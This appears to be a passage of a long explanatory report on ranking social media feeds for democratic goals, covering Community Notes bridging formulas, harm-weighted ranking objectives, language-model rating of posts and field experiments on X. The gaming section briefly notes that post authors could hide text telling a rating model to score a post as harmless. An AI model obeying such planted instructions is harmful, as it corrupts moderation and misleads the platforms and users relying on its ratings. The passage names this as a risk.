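| 0.5 points | 1.25% | 0.36% |
| 1 point | 2.5% | 0.71% |
| 2 points | 5% | 1.43% |

Nyhan and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in likely voters' vote choices, and Guess's team designed theirs to detect 1.5. Every figure in the last column is smaller. A feed as widely used as Facebook's could therefore swing a two-point race through an effect too small for either experiment to detect reliably. The number of participants needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a change of 0.36 points would take about 20 times as many people, or nearly half a million.

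The formula assumes that everyone who switches their vote switches in the same direction. A feed that moves equal numbers of people each way can make a country angrier without changing who wins. X's ranking did favor one side, and its effects on opinion were larger than most of the figures in the table, but people who change their opinions don't always change their votes. The shift over the Trump investigations seems to have come mainly from his more loyal supporters, who would probably have voted for him anyway. If one in ten of the people who changed their minds about the investigations also changed their vote, 0.55% of users would switch. On a platform that a fifth of voters use, that would be enough to overturn a margin of about 0.2 points.

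## Which idea of democracy should be built in, and who decides?

A company that wanted its feed to serve democracy would first have to decide what that means, because political theorists disagree about what a democracy needs from its citizens. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) sorts their answers into liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical ideas of democracy, and describes a news feed to suit each.

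### Four ideas of democracy

In a hypothetical town, voters will decide next month whether to replace a trailer park with 400 apartments. Dana, one of the voters, mostly reads about football.

| Idea of democracy | What it values most | What Dana's feed might show |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Freedom to choose, privacy, dispersed power | Football, plus a clear notice of the vote and each side's position shortly beforehand |
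| Participatory | Active citizens, inclusion of every significant group | Some football, plus lively background stories on housing, with each view given space in proportion to its support |
| Deliberative | Open-mindedness, reasoned debate | Equal space for both sides in a calm tone, including arguments Dana hasn't met before |
| Critical | Attention to people whom public debate ignores | Angry first-hand accounts from trailer park residents who would lose their homes |

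Liberal theorists think Dana has no duty to take an interest in housing. In their view, citizens control politicians by voting, and between elections the press can act as what the political scientist John Zaller called a "burglar alarm", which goes off only when something needs attention. Some liberals even think public life goes better if most people stay out of policy debates. Participatory theorists expect citizens to help govern, so Dana needs background knowledge and perhaps encouragement. Deliberative theorists care most about whether she has faced the arguments against her own view. A feed can't challenge her opinions without some record of them, so these theorists have a use for personal data.

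Helberger points out that a feed built around users' interests scores well by the liberal standard but badly by the participatory one. Rousing stories that bring people to a public meeting may be too heated for deliberative theorists. They also consider filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already like or agree with, a serious threat. But a liberal could welcome a bubble that helps experts deepen their knowledge, and a critical theorist could welcome one in which marginalised people find the courage to speak. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard".

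The four ideas partly overlap. A post that gives Dana the wrong date for the vote has no value under any of them. But a company that removes such posts still has to rank thousands of honest ones.

### Measuring a feed against an ideal

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures for comparing news feeds with these ideas of democracy. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) expressed the measures as distances on a common scale from 0 to 1.

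| Measure | Compares a user's feed with | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | What the user has read before | Topics, or difficulty of the text |
| Fragmentation | Other users' feeds | News stories covered |
| Activation | All available articles | Strength of emotion |
| Representation | All available articles | Parties or viewpoints mentioned |
| Alternative voices | All available articles | Share of people from minority groups |

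Whether a high score is good depends on the idea of democracy the feed is meant to serve. A liberal feed should stay close to the user's usual topics and may differ a lot from other people's feeds, while a participatory feed should go beyond those topics and resemble other people's feeds. A deliberative feed should score low on activation, and a critical feed should score high.

Dana's town can show how the representation measure works. Suppose three-quarters of all available articles on the vote favour the apartments and a quarter oppose them. Her feed has three articles, the top one against the apartments and the other two for them. Readers pay less attention further down a list, so each article gets a weight of 1 divided by its position: 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The opposing article then has 55% of the total weight and the other two share 45%. The distance is:

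distance = √( H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] ÷ 2 )

P is the mix of views among all available articles, Q is the weighted mix in the feed, and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, which measures how evenly mixed something is. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. With two categories, entropy is 0 if everything falls into one and 1 for an even split. Here H(M) is 0.970, H(P) is 0.811 and H(Q) is 0.994, so the distance is √0.067, or 0.26.

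The published measure compares a feed only with the mix of available articles, a proportional target that suits participatory democracy. The last two columns below apply the same formula to an even split, which suits deliberative democracy, and to the reverse of the available mix, which suits critical democracy.

| Order of articles in the feed | Distance from proportional (75% for, 25% against) | Distance from equal (50/50) | Distance from inverse (25% for, 75% against) |
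|---|---|---|---|
| For, against, for | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Against, for, for | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Against, against, for | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| For, for, for | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

No feed comes close to all three targets. The top two rows contain the same mix of articles, but moving the opposing article up one place makes a nearly proportional feed nearly equal. The bottom row shows a weakness in the published measure, which gives the size of a departure from the supply but not its direction. A critical feed should be far from the supply, but a feed that leaves out the opponents altogether is also far from it.

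The same problem came up with real data. Vrijenhoek and colleagues applied their measures to MSN News reading records from autumn 2019, comparing a random selection of articles with four systems trained to predict clicks. The trained systems stayed closer to users' usual topics, as a liberal would want, with distances of 0.57 to 0.58 against 0.66 for the random selection. On representation, the random selection was furthest from the supply, at 0.26 against 0.12 to 0.14 for the trained systems. On these scores alone, it would be the best feed under the critical idea of democracy, but the researchers don't accept that conclusion.

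Their labels are also rough. They counted a person in the news as a minority voice if the software found no Wikipedia page for them. This rule could include a wealthy local landlord and exclude a famous civil rights leader, and they acknowledge that it is greatly oversimplified. Still, the approach requires someone to write down the target. *D-RDW* (2025) goes further with a recommender that works towards target mixes chosen in advance.

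### Is dislike of opponents the right thing to reduce?

Researchers who study feeds and politics more often aim to reduce affective polarization. The argument for this goal is that people who detest the other side may excuse their own politicians' failures, follow their party blindly or tolerate violence. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, a review of the research, lists these fears and finds the evidence for them mixed.

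The main evidence against the target comes from *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023), which reports five experiments with 12,341 Americans. In one method, participants played a game for money with a generous partner they believed supported the other party. Afterwards they felt warmer towards that party, enough to undo roughly three decades of growing dislike, and were less inclined to avoid its supporters. But the researchers found no sign that participants became more committed to democratic norms or judged their own representatives differently. Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested three other ways of reducing dislike on 8,385 people in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, and found that none improved those attitudes.

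Results from other countries are less discouraging. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment by Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues in nine democracies, with about 2,000 people in each country. They told a third of the participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. In most countries, feelings towards the least-liked party's supporters warmed by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Across all nine, the exercise made people less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of everyone's right to vote and of the other party's right to stand. It didn't change their support for aggression, tolerance of politicians who break rules, or satisfaction with democracy.

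*Affective Polarization and Democratic Erosion* reports an experiment run two weeks before a plebiscite in a country where few people identified with a party. Researchers briefly made some participants more polarized, and those participants' support for democracy fell sharply.

Berntzen's exercise had little effect in the United States. He suggests that dislike there may be too entrenched for an experiment to reduce. That can't explain the earlier American results, because the experiments by Broockman and colleagues did reduce dislike, but views about democratic norms didn't change. A better guess is that the link between the two is weak in the United States. It may be stronger elsewhere, though listing similarities could also remind people directly that their opponents are fellow citizens with rights, whether or not they come to like them more.

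If partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes are only weakly linked, designers may need different tools for each. Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu tested whether the same treatments reduce both in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. According to the Niskanen Center's *How to reduce partisan animosity*, many of the treatments reduced animosity, but only some reduced support for antidemocratic practices. Some researchers therefore account for antidemocratic attitudes directly in the ranking objective.

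The measure can also change for the wrong reasons. If a scandal lowers someone's rating of her own party from 80 to 50 and she still gives the other party 20, the gap between her ratings halves, although she dislikes her opponents as much as before. And if the opposing party's leader refuses to accept an election defeat, her rating of that party may fall to 5, and the gap widens because she is defending democracy.

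A deeper objection comes from agonism, a school of democratic theory that treats political conflict as permanent and legitimate. Agonists think citizens should see each other as adversaries entitled to fight for their side, not as enemies. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders has wrongly ignored agonism and relied on liberal and deliberative theories, which look for rational ways to resolve disagreements.

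In Dana's town, the trailer park residents' posts might well make readers angry with the council members who back the apartments. A feed could lower affective polarization by hiding those posts, but an agonist would say it silenced people with a real grievance. This is a good argument against demoting anger in general, but it applies much less to posts that call opponents subhuman or say they shouldn't be allowed to vote, because those posts deny that the other side is a legitimate adversary.

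Reducing dislike still has some value if it makes people less likely to shun or mistreat their neighbours. But it is a poor proxy for the health of a democracy, at least in the United States. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* finds little evidence of a direct link between affective polarization and the decline of American institutions, although polarization has probably made it harder for them to function.

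### Staff and users as deciders

Company staff make most of these choices. Vrijenhoek and colleagues would let each media organisation pick an idea of democracy that fits its own values. That is reasonable for a newspaper, because its readers usually know its outlook and can buy a different paper. It is harder to defend for a platform, because supporters of every party use it to reach each other and its staff work out of public view.

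Staff can still control the decision when a platform surveys its users, because they can choose questions that produce the answers they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

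Platforms could instead let users choose for themselves, but few users do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few percent of users on most platforms use the controls that affect ranking, apart from following accounts. One platform raised use as much as tenfold by prompting people or putting a control on every post. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10% of users had left the ranked feed.

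Default settings matter far more than whether users can change them. An internal Meta document from 2021, made public in a court case, compared two ways of offering users a feed without like counts. When people had to turn the feature on themselves, 0.72% did, compared with 35% who left it on when Meta turned it on for them. Meta's staff chose the default, and that choice made the share of people using the feature almost 50 times larger.

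We also can't infer people's wishes from the settings they leave unchanged. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a 2026 poll of Americans, found that 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. An earlier poll, in YouGov's *Democrats twice as likely as Republicans to say misinformation*, found a similar split by age. Adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds to chronological ones by 51% to 30%, while the public as a whole leaned toward chronological feeds.

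A company that followed the majority of the public would therefore go against the wishes of many of its heaviest users. It also might not get a more democratic feed. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, the chronological feed had less incivility but more posts from untrustworthy sources.

Feedback that users rarely give can still be informative. A 2022 Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company trained a model on signals such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post, and used its predictions to rank posts for everyone, viral inflammatory posts fell by 8 to 10%. Users were also about 4% more likely to say in surveys that posts helped them understand political issues. Organised groups can learn to press "X" on their opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much these signals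 count.

### Controls in plain language

People might use controls more if they could simply write what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a system that accepts requests such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". A language model first judges how well many sample items match many sample requests. The researchers then train a smaller, faster model to imitate those judgments, so that a new request takes effect at once. The result enters the ranking objective as one more term:

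score = usual score + control weight × match with the request

The control weight determines whether a user's request has any effect. In the earlier example, suppose a user asks for more local news and no insults, and the system rates how well each item matches that request: 0.4 for the dog photo, 0.9 for the city budget story and 0 for the insult.

| Control weight | Dog photo | Budget story | Insult | Post in first place |
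|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.148 | 0.068 | 0.223 | Insult |
| 0.05 | 0.168 | 0.113 | 0.223 | Insult |
| 0.2 | 0.228 | 0.248 | 0.223 | Budget story |

At a weight of 0.05 the user has spoken and the insult still comes first. Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to set this weight, though they say users potentially could. (In their own tests they got better results by combining each item's position in the two rankings instead of the raw scores, but the weight has the same role.)

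In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and their engagement didn't fall. This is encouraging, but the setting was very different from politics on a large platform. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also doubted that people who ignore simple buttons would write whole sentences.

Giving users control, however well it works, also means choosing the liberal idea of democracy. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users wanted fewer attacks on their own side but were content with attacks on their opponents. A system that gave users exactly what they wanted would leave the people under attack no better off.

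### Panels and elected bodies

Organisers could select a representative panel of the public by lot, give the members time to hear evidence, and ask them what the ranking should aim for. Unlike the few people who use the app's controls, the members would resemble the population, including those who never open the app. They would also have a reason to learn about the subject, which people answering a one-line survey don't have.

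Meta has convened panels of this sort, called Community Forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. One in December 2022 brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and another in 2023 discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Neither dealt with how feeds are ranked. Meta chose the subjects and kept the final decision, so the panels could only advise it. Whoever writes a panel's questions also has the same power as the staff who word the surveys.

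Public acceptance could also be a problem. In the earlier YouGov poll, only 4% of Americans wanted an editorial team or an appointed user to select their posts. But people may feel differently about a panel that sets general rules, such as how much weight to give reliable sources, and doesn't select anyone's posts.

Elected bodies have the clearest right to decide for everyone, because people who don't use the platform can vote too. But their conflict of interest is also the clearest, since the feed ranks politicians' posts. A governing party could define "divisive" content so that it covered the party's critics. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* found that Americans oppose government oversight of social media. It adds that American courts have blocked many state laws on free speech grounds, including restrictions on algorithmic feeds for young people.

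Who should decide probably depends on the decision. Dana is the best judge of how much football she wants, but she shouldn't decide alone whether a false voting date reaches her neighbours, because much of the harm would fall on them. A legislature could ban that kind of post fairly safely, since all four ideas of democracy support a ban. But reasonable people disagree about whether each side should get proportional or equal space, and the governing party has a stake in the answer. An independent panel would be most useful for that choice, provided that the company has to act on the panel's conclusions or explain in public why it won't.

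### The charge of paternalism

When a feed steers Dana from football to housing policy, someone has decided what is good for her. Helberger notes that liberals have long accused the press of patronising its readers. The line between educating people and manipulating them is hard to draw, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves describe the participatory model as paternalistic.

Defenders of such feeds usually reply that ranking by engagement is already a choice of values. X's engineers chose to count a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like in the 2023 formula, and ten times as much in the code released in August 2026. Vrijenhoek and colleagues write that most current recommenders follow the liberal model "inadvertently". A chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it favours people who post most often.

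This reply works against the view that a company leaves users alone if it doesn't change its formula, but it doesn't show that all value choices respect users equally. If the feed shows Dana football because she wants it, the values in the feed are her own, which isn't true if it shows her housing policy for her own good.

But engagement ranking has this advantage only to the extent that engagement reveals what people want. Maria, in the earlier example, saw more of a senator she couldn't stand because she kept arguing under the senator's posts, though she never asked to see more. Helberger writes that under liberal theory, recommendations must reflect people's free choices, and automatic selections that users can't understand or change are suspect. A company could therefore have good liberal reasons to rely less on predicted replies, without any theory about how citizens ought to spend their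 time.

Paternalism also means interfering with people for their own good, so the charge doesn't apply to changes that protect someone else. If a platform demotes the joke that made a dozen poll workers quit, it is protecting the voters who would have to wait in line. The demotion may still be a mistake or an unjustified limit on speech.

The charge is strongest against nudges that aim to make users better citizens. A company can soften the charge by labelling the nudge and letting people switch it off. But few people change a default, so the company will still have made the decision for most users.

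## How is a democratic goal written into a ranking objective?

A ranking formula works only with numbers, so engineers have to turn the chosen democratic goal into a number for each post. That number can come from an attitude scale borrowed from social science, agreement between people who usually disagree, or predicted answers to a survey question.

### Scoring posts on an attitude scale

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from the eight measures of antidemocratic attitudes in Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu's megastudy:

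- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

The megastudy used these to measure people. To rate posts, Jia and colleagues wrote a codebook for judging how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). For dislike of opponents, the codebook lists two features, partisan name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post gets 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one and 3 if it has both. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

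Two of the researchers rated 405 political posts from public Facebook pages. Their agreement was 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In March 2023 the team randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds made from these posts, or to no feed. Participants with a feed read 60 posts in about seven minutes on average. Everyone then rated the other party from 0 to 100. The table shows how much less participants disliked the other party than those who had read the engagement-ranked feed.

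| Feed | Reduction in dislike, in points | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Antidemocratic posts at the bottom | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Chronological | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Antidemocratic posts behind a warning | 3.2 (not significant) | 0.18 |
| Balanced between left and right | 1.0 (not significant) | 0.06 |

Moving antidemocratic posts to the bottom helped, but a chronological feed helped about as much. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in the other party's areas. Only the feed with warnings made people feel that the platform threatened free speech.

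People can't rate every post on a platform, so in a second study the team gave the codebook to the language model GPT-4 as instructions. They refined the wording on 205 of the posts and tested it on the other 200. GPT-4's totals ranked the posts in much the same order as the human totals, with a rank correlation of 0.75. A third study, in June 2023, tested feeds using each set of ratings on 558 new participants. Dislike averaged 74.8 after the engagement feed, 69.0 after the feed with human ratings and 69.3 after the feed with GPT-4's, so automating the ratings made almost no difference.

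The effects would probably differ in size on real platforms. Every post in the prepared feeds was political, while politics is a small part of most people's feeds, and the researchers measured attitudes only minutes after the reading. Their engagement feed also ranked posts in the same order for everyone, by total likes, comments and shares, instead of predicting what each person would do. People spent about as long on the re-ranked feeds as on the engagement feed, but that doesn't show whether they would come back the next day. Experiments on people's own feeds are a better guide to both the size of the effects and whether people return.

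### Finding agreement between opposing camps

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then has to decide which notes to show everyone. Meta adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025. It predicts each rating as follows:

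rating = average + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls the first three parts the general mood, the contributor's friendliness and the note's helpfulness. The last part is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program looks for the numbers that best reproduce millions of past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. People who regularly agree end up with similar viewpoints.

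To see why a note that only one side loves will fail, suppose that the average is 0.3, all rater terms are zero, and raters have a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). If L and R are the mean ratings that a note gets from each camp, then:

L = 0.3 + note term − note viewpoint

R = 0.3 + note term + note viewpoint

Adding the two equations gives the note term, and subtracting them gives the viewpoint:

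note term = (L + R) ÷ 2 − 0.3

note viewpoint = (R − L) ÷ 2

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X publishes a note if its note term is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks. In the table, 90 raters on the left and 10 on the right have rated three invented notes.

| Note | Mean rating, left | Mean rating, right | Simple average | Note term | Note viewpoint | Passes? |
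|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.50 | No |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.25 | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

Note A fails even though 90% of its raters approve of it, while Note C passes with a lower average, because each camp's mean counts equally regardless of how many raters the camp has. Even if everyone on the left finds a note helpful, it needs a mean of at least 0.4 from the right to pass.

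The real system also adds a penalty that pulls the note term towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte shows that this works like adding about nine ratings of zero to each note:

published note term = raw note term × ratings ÷ (ratings + 8.97)

Note C therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and note B needs 72. This keeps X from publishing notes just because a few friends rated them well, but it is slow. About 530,000 waiting notes met X's other main conditions, and a third of them had good enough ratings but too few. Many will never get more. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

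X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared, and Meta publishes 6%. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that a visible note cuts reshares of a misleading post by 45 to 62%, but that about 80% of a post's engagement has typically happened by the time a note appears. To address this, X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes since July 2025, though more notes don't help much if there are too few raters. Later that year it added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. In July 2026 Elon Musk said X would also message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule added about 36,000 notes, but for notes that X also published,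 it was only 0.9 hours faster at the median.

Platforms could use bridging to rank posts as well as notes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook study, which found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience were of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side.

But agreement is not the same as truth. If one camp refuses to believe that an election was fair, an accurate note about the count will look like note A. The system also recognises only one kind of disagreement, because X describes each viewpoint with a single number "to avoid overfitting", as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, points out that bridging can't correct biases of omission, since people can only rate notes that someone has written.

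### Predicting survey answers

Platforms show item-level surveys to a small random sample of users. Cunningham and colleagues explain that random sampling helps because a small minority of users produces most likes and comments, and organised groups can influence the ranking by pressing a button. It is harder to organise people to answer a survey that most of them will never see. A model then predicts everyone else's answers from information about the post, the user and the engagement so far. It works like a model that predicts likes, but has much less training data.

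One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and users' real answers, which means that the predictions account for only 4% of the variation. They can still be useful across many posts. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve and the feed shows each user the top tenth of posts by prediction, the average answer rises by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with about 1.75 for a perfect model. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook cut views of misinformation by 12% after adding predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts.

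Accuracy also varies by subject. Several platforms told the workshop that a single model could perform differently on posts about cats and posts about politics, so a company that checks only overall accuracy could miss a failure on the posts that matter most for democracy.

The wording of a survey question determines what the model learns to predict. Cunningham and colleagues report that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them and when asked whether it would anger others. The second question is closer to a societal goal, but it is easier to get wrong because users have to guess about other people. The answer options also matter. Users give most posts a 4 or 5 out of 5, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so the answers barely separate decent posts from excellent ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and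 four positive ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding".

### Setting a price on harm

However engineers obtain the new number, they can add it to the ranking objective in the same way as any other signal. For a harm score, the formula is:

score = engagement − λ × harm

The ranking weight λ (lambda) is the amount of predicted engagement that the company will give up to avoid one unit of harm. The three posts from the opening example had engagement scores of 0.148 (the dog photo), 0.068 (the city budget story) and 0.223 (the insult). Suppose that coders using Jia and colleagues' codebook give the insult a total of 16 and the other two posts the minimum of 8. Rescaling the totals so that 8 becomes 0 and 24 becomes 1 gives the insult a harm score of 0.5 and the other posts a score of 0.

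The last two columns of the table show total engagement and total harm for the whole feed, with the three positions weighted 1, 1/2 and 1/3, as in the example of Dana's feed.

| λ | Insult's score | Order of the feed | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 | Insult, dog, budget | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.173 | Insult, dog, budget | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | Dog, insult, budget | 0.282 | 0.250 |
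| 0.4 | 0.023 | Dog, budget, insult | 0.256 | 0.167 |

The three different orders in the table form the Pareto frontier. Three other orders are possible, but each causes the same harm as one of these and gets less engagement. The feed changes only when λ passes 0.15 or 0.31, so a company could announce a λ of 0.1 without changing what users see.

The first change reduces engagement by 12% and halves the harm. The second loses another 8% of engagement and removes much less harm. Per unit of harm avoided, the engagement lost is 0.15 for the first change and 0.31 for the second, which are the values of λ at which the order switches. A company can calculate how much engagement each change loses, but the calculation can't settle whether a calmer feed is worth the loss. When Jia and colleagues moved antidemocratic posts to the bottom of the feed, they ignored engagement altogether, which amounts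 to using a very large λ.

A real objective could include several such terms, for example a bonus for bridging and another for predicted survey answers. Somebody would have to choose a weight for each.

### Libraries of values

Some researchers let users set the weights. In *Alexandria* (2025), Kolluri, Su and colleagues collected 145 values from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a study of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped the values that a reader couldn't recognise in a single post, or that depended too much on personal taste, which left 111. They then merged values that tended to occur in the same posts and ended up with 78, among them wisdom, tolerance and accuracy.

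Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from a user's ranked feed on X. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has selected. The extension multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value, from −1 to 1, and adds the results. If a user sets tolerance to 1 and spam to −0.5, a post that scores 2 on tolerance and 1 on spam gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The extension sorts the posts by this total, which takes five to ten seconds.

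In an experiment with 257 users, people who could choose from the full library of 78 values used broad values less than people with a shorter list from a single source. The average weight on equality was 0.07 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, perhaps because people with the full library could pick something more specific, such as compassion or broadmindedness. The most popular choices had little to do with politics. People wanted more cheerful, useful or wise posts and less spam.

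Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use the same kind of sum with the 19 basic values on Schwartz's list, which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 6. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with conflicting values, such as caring and power, on opposite sides. When users could adjust all 19, the order of their feeds was almost unrelated to X's (average rank correlation 0.06). They mostly moved up posts about other people's welfare. This suggests that people would use such controls to get a different feed, though the participants were paid and had to change at least one setting.

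Neither system can handle a goal that concerns the feed as a whole. Kolluri and colleagues had to drop "diversity of content" from their library because no single post is diverse. Vrijenhoek and colleagues' representation measure captures balance between parties, but ranking for that balance would need a formula that scores each post in light of those already chosen.

### Writing the objective as an instruction

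A language model can also rank a whole list by following instructions in plain English. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on YouTube, using the viewing records of 97 American adults and the 30 videos that YouTube recommended at each step. In one prompt, they asked the model only to match the person's recent viewing. In the other, they also asked it to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints and to demote conspiratorial or extreme videos.

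The table shows the results for people who had been watching right-leaning videos. Each figure is the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranks above one that is neither, so a random order would give 0.50.

| Who ordered the list | Matching only | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |

YouTube's own order scored 0.48. With two of the three models, personalisation alone therefore ranked extreme videos higher than YouTube did, and adding a few sentences of instruction more than reversed this. The added instructions removed most of the gain in relevance, but the lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's. They were not detectably more politically diverse than YouTube's, although the prompt included that goal. Nobody watched the re-ranked lists, so the experiment can't show how viewers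 would have reacted.

This method is flexible, but it makes the trade-off harder to inspect. With a formula, an auditor can work out the trade-off from λ. Here it depends on how a particular model interprets a paragraph, and the same paragraph had quite different effects on the three models. A company that upgraded its model could change its feed's politics without editing its objective.

### Errors in the harm score

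Language models often agree with the average human rater better than individual raters do. In the Alexandria tests, the model's ratings were off by 0.45 on the three-step scale, while single raters were off by 0.61. But Jia and colleagues warn that a model that copies the average also copies its mistakes. If most raters misread a joke or a slang term from a minority community, the model will make the same mistake on every post that contains it.

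Even if a classifier is fairly accurate, many of its flags will be wrong when what it detects is rare. A classifier might catch 88% of harmful posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 posts are harmful, it flags 880 of them and 450 harmless posts, so about a third of its flags are wrong. If only 100 are harmful, it flags 88 of them and 495 harmless posts, so about 85% of its flags are wrong.

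Rarity was also a problem in Jia and colleagues' second study, where the researchers found almost no support for undemocratic practices in the test posts and gave about 99% of them the lowest rating. GPT-4's ratings differed from theirs on more than a quarter of the posts, and agreement on this measure was slightly worse than chance. The instructions may partly explain this. They require the model to give a 2 for "support for undemocratic practices" to any post that contains name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if it supports no such practice. Under that rule, an angry post from the trailer park residents in Dana's town would be shown to fewer people. The disagreement did little damage to the overall ranking because the human ratings varied so little on this measure, but this measure is the closest to what most people mean by a threat to democracy.

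### Gaming and new proxies

People who post for reach will also learn what the score penalises. Suppose the person who wrote the insult drops the name-calling but keeps the contempt, and the total falls from 16 to 12, making the harm score 0.25. At a λ of 0.2 the post scores 0.223 − 0.05 = 0.173, which puts it back above the dog post. The objective has worked if the new version is less hostile, but the harm score can also fall because the hostility has moved into sarcasm or a picture that the model can't interpret. Authors could also hide text in a post that instructs the model to rate it as harmless.

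Bridging can be manipulated. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20% of raters, acting together, could block helpful notes. Other research found that accounts can gain influence by pretending to agree across party lines.

A harm score is also a proxy, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about missing attributes applies to it as much as to clicks. Jia and colleagues' score covers eight antidemocratic attitudes, but ranking by it reduced only dislike of the other party, which is weakly linked to democratic commitment in the United States. A company could report a falling harm score for years while its users' willingness to accept an election defeat stayed the same.

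To notice this, the platform would need a measure outside the formula, such as a regular survey that asks ordinary users and a holdout group whether the loser of an election should concede. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group. A large platform could easily survey that many, but it would have to wait months for the answer, while the harm score is available every day.

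## What do the alternatives achieve, and what do they cost in engagement?

Jia and colleagues tested their harm score on prepared lists of political posts, which people read for about seven minutes. Later experiments changed people's own feeds for periods of a week to six months. Several used a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends to a user's computer and reorders them before they appear. Researchers don't need the platform's permission for this, but the extension has no effect on phones.

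### Less hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, started from the same eight attitudes as Jia and colleagues. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post on X expressed, and the researchers classified posts with at least four as hostile. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

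In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day experiment. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, while control groups saw posts in X's own order. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by 23% in the second.

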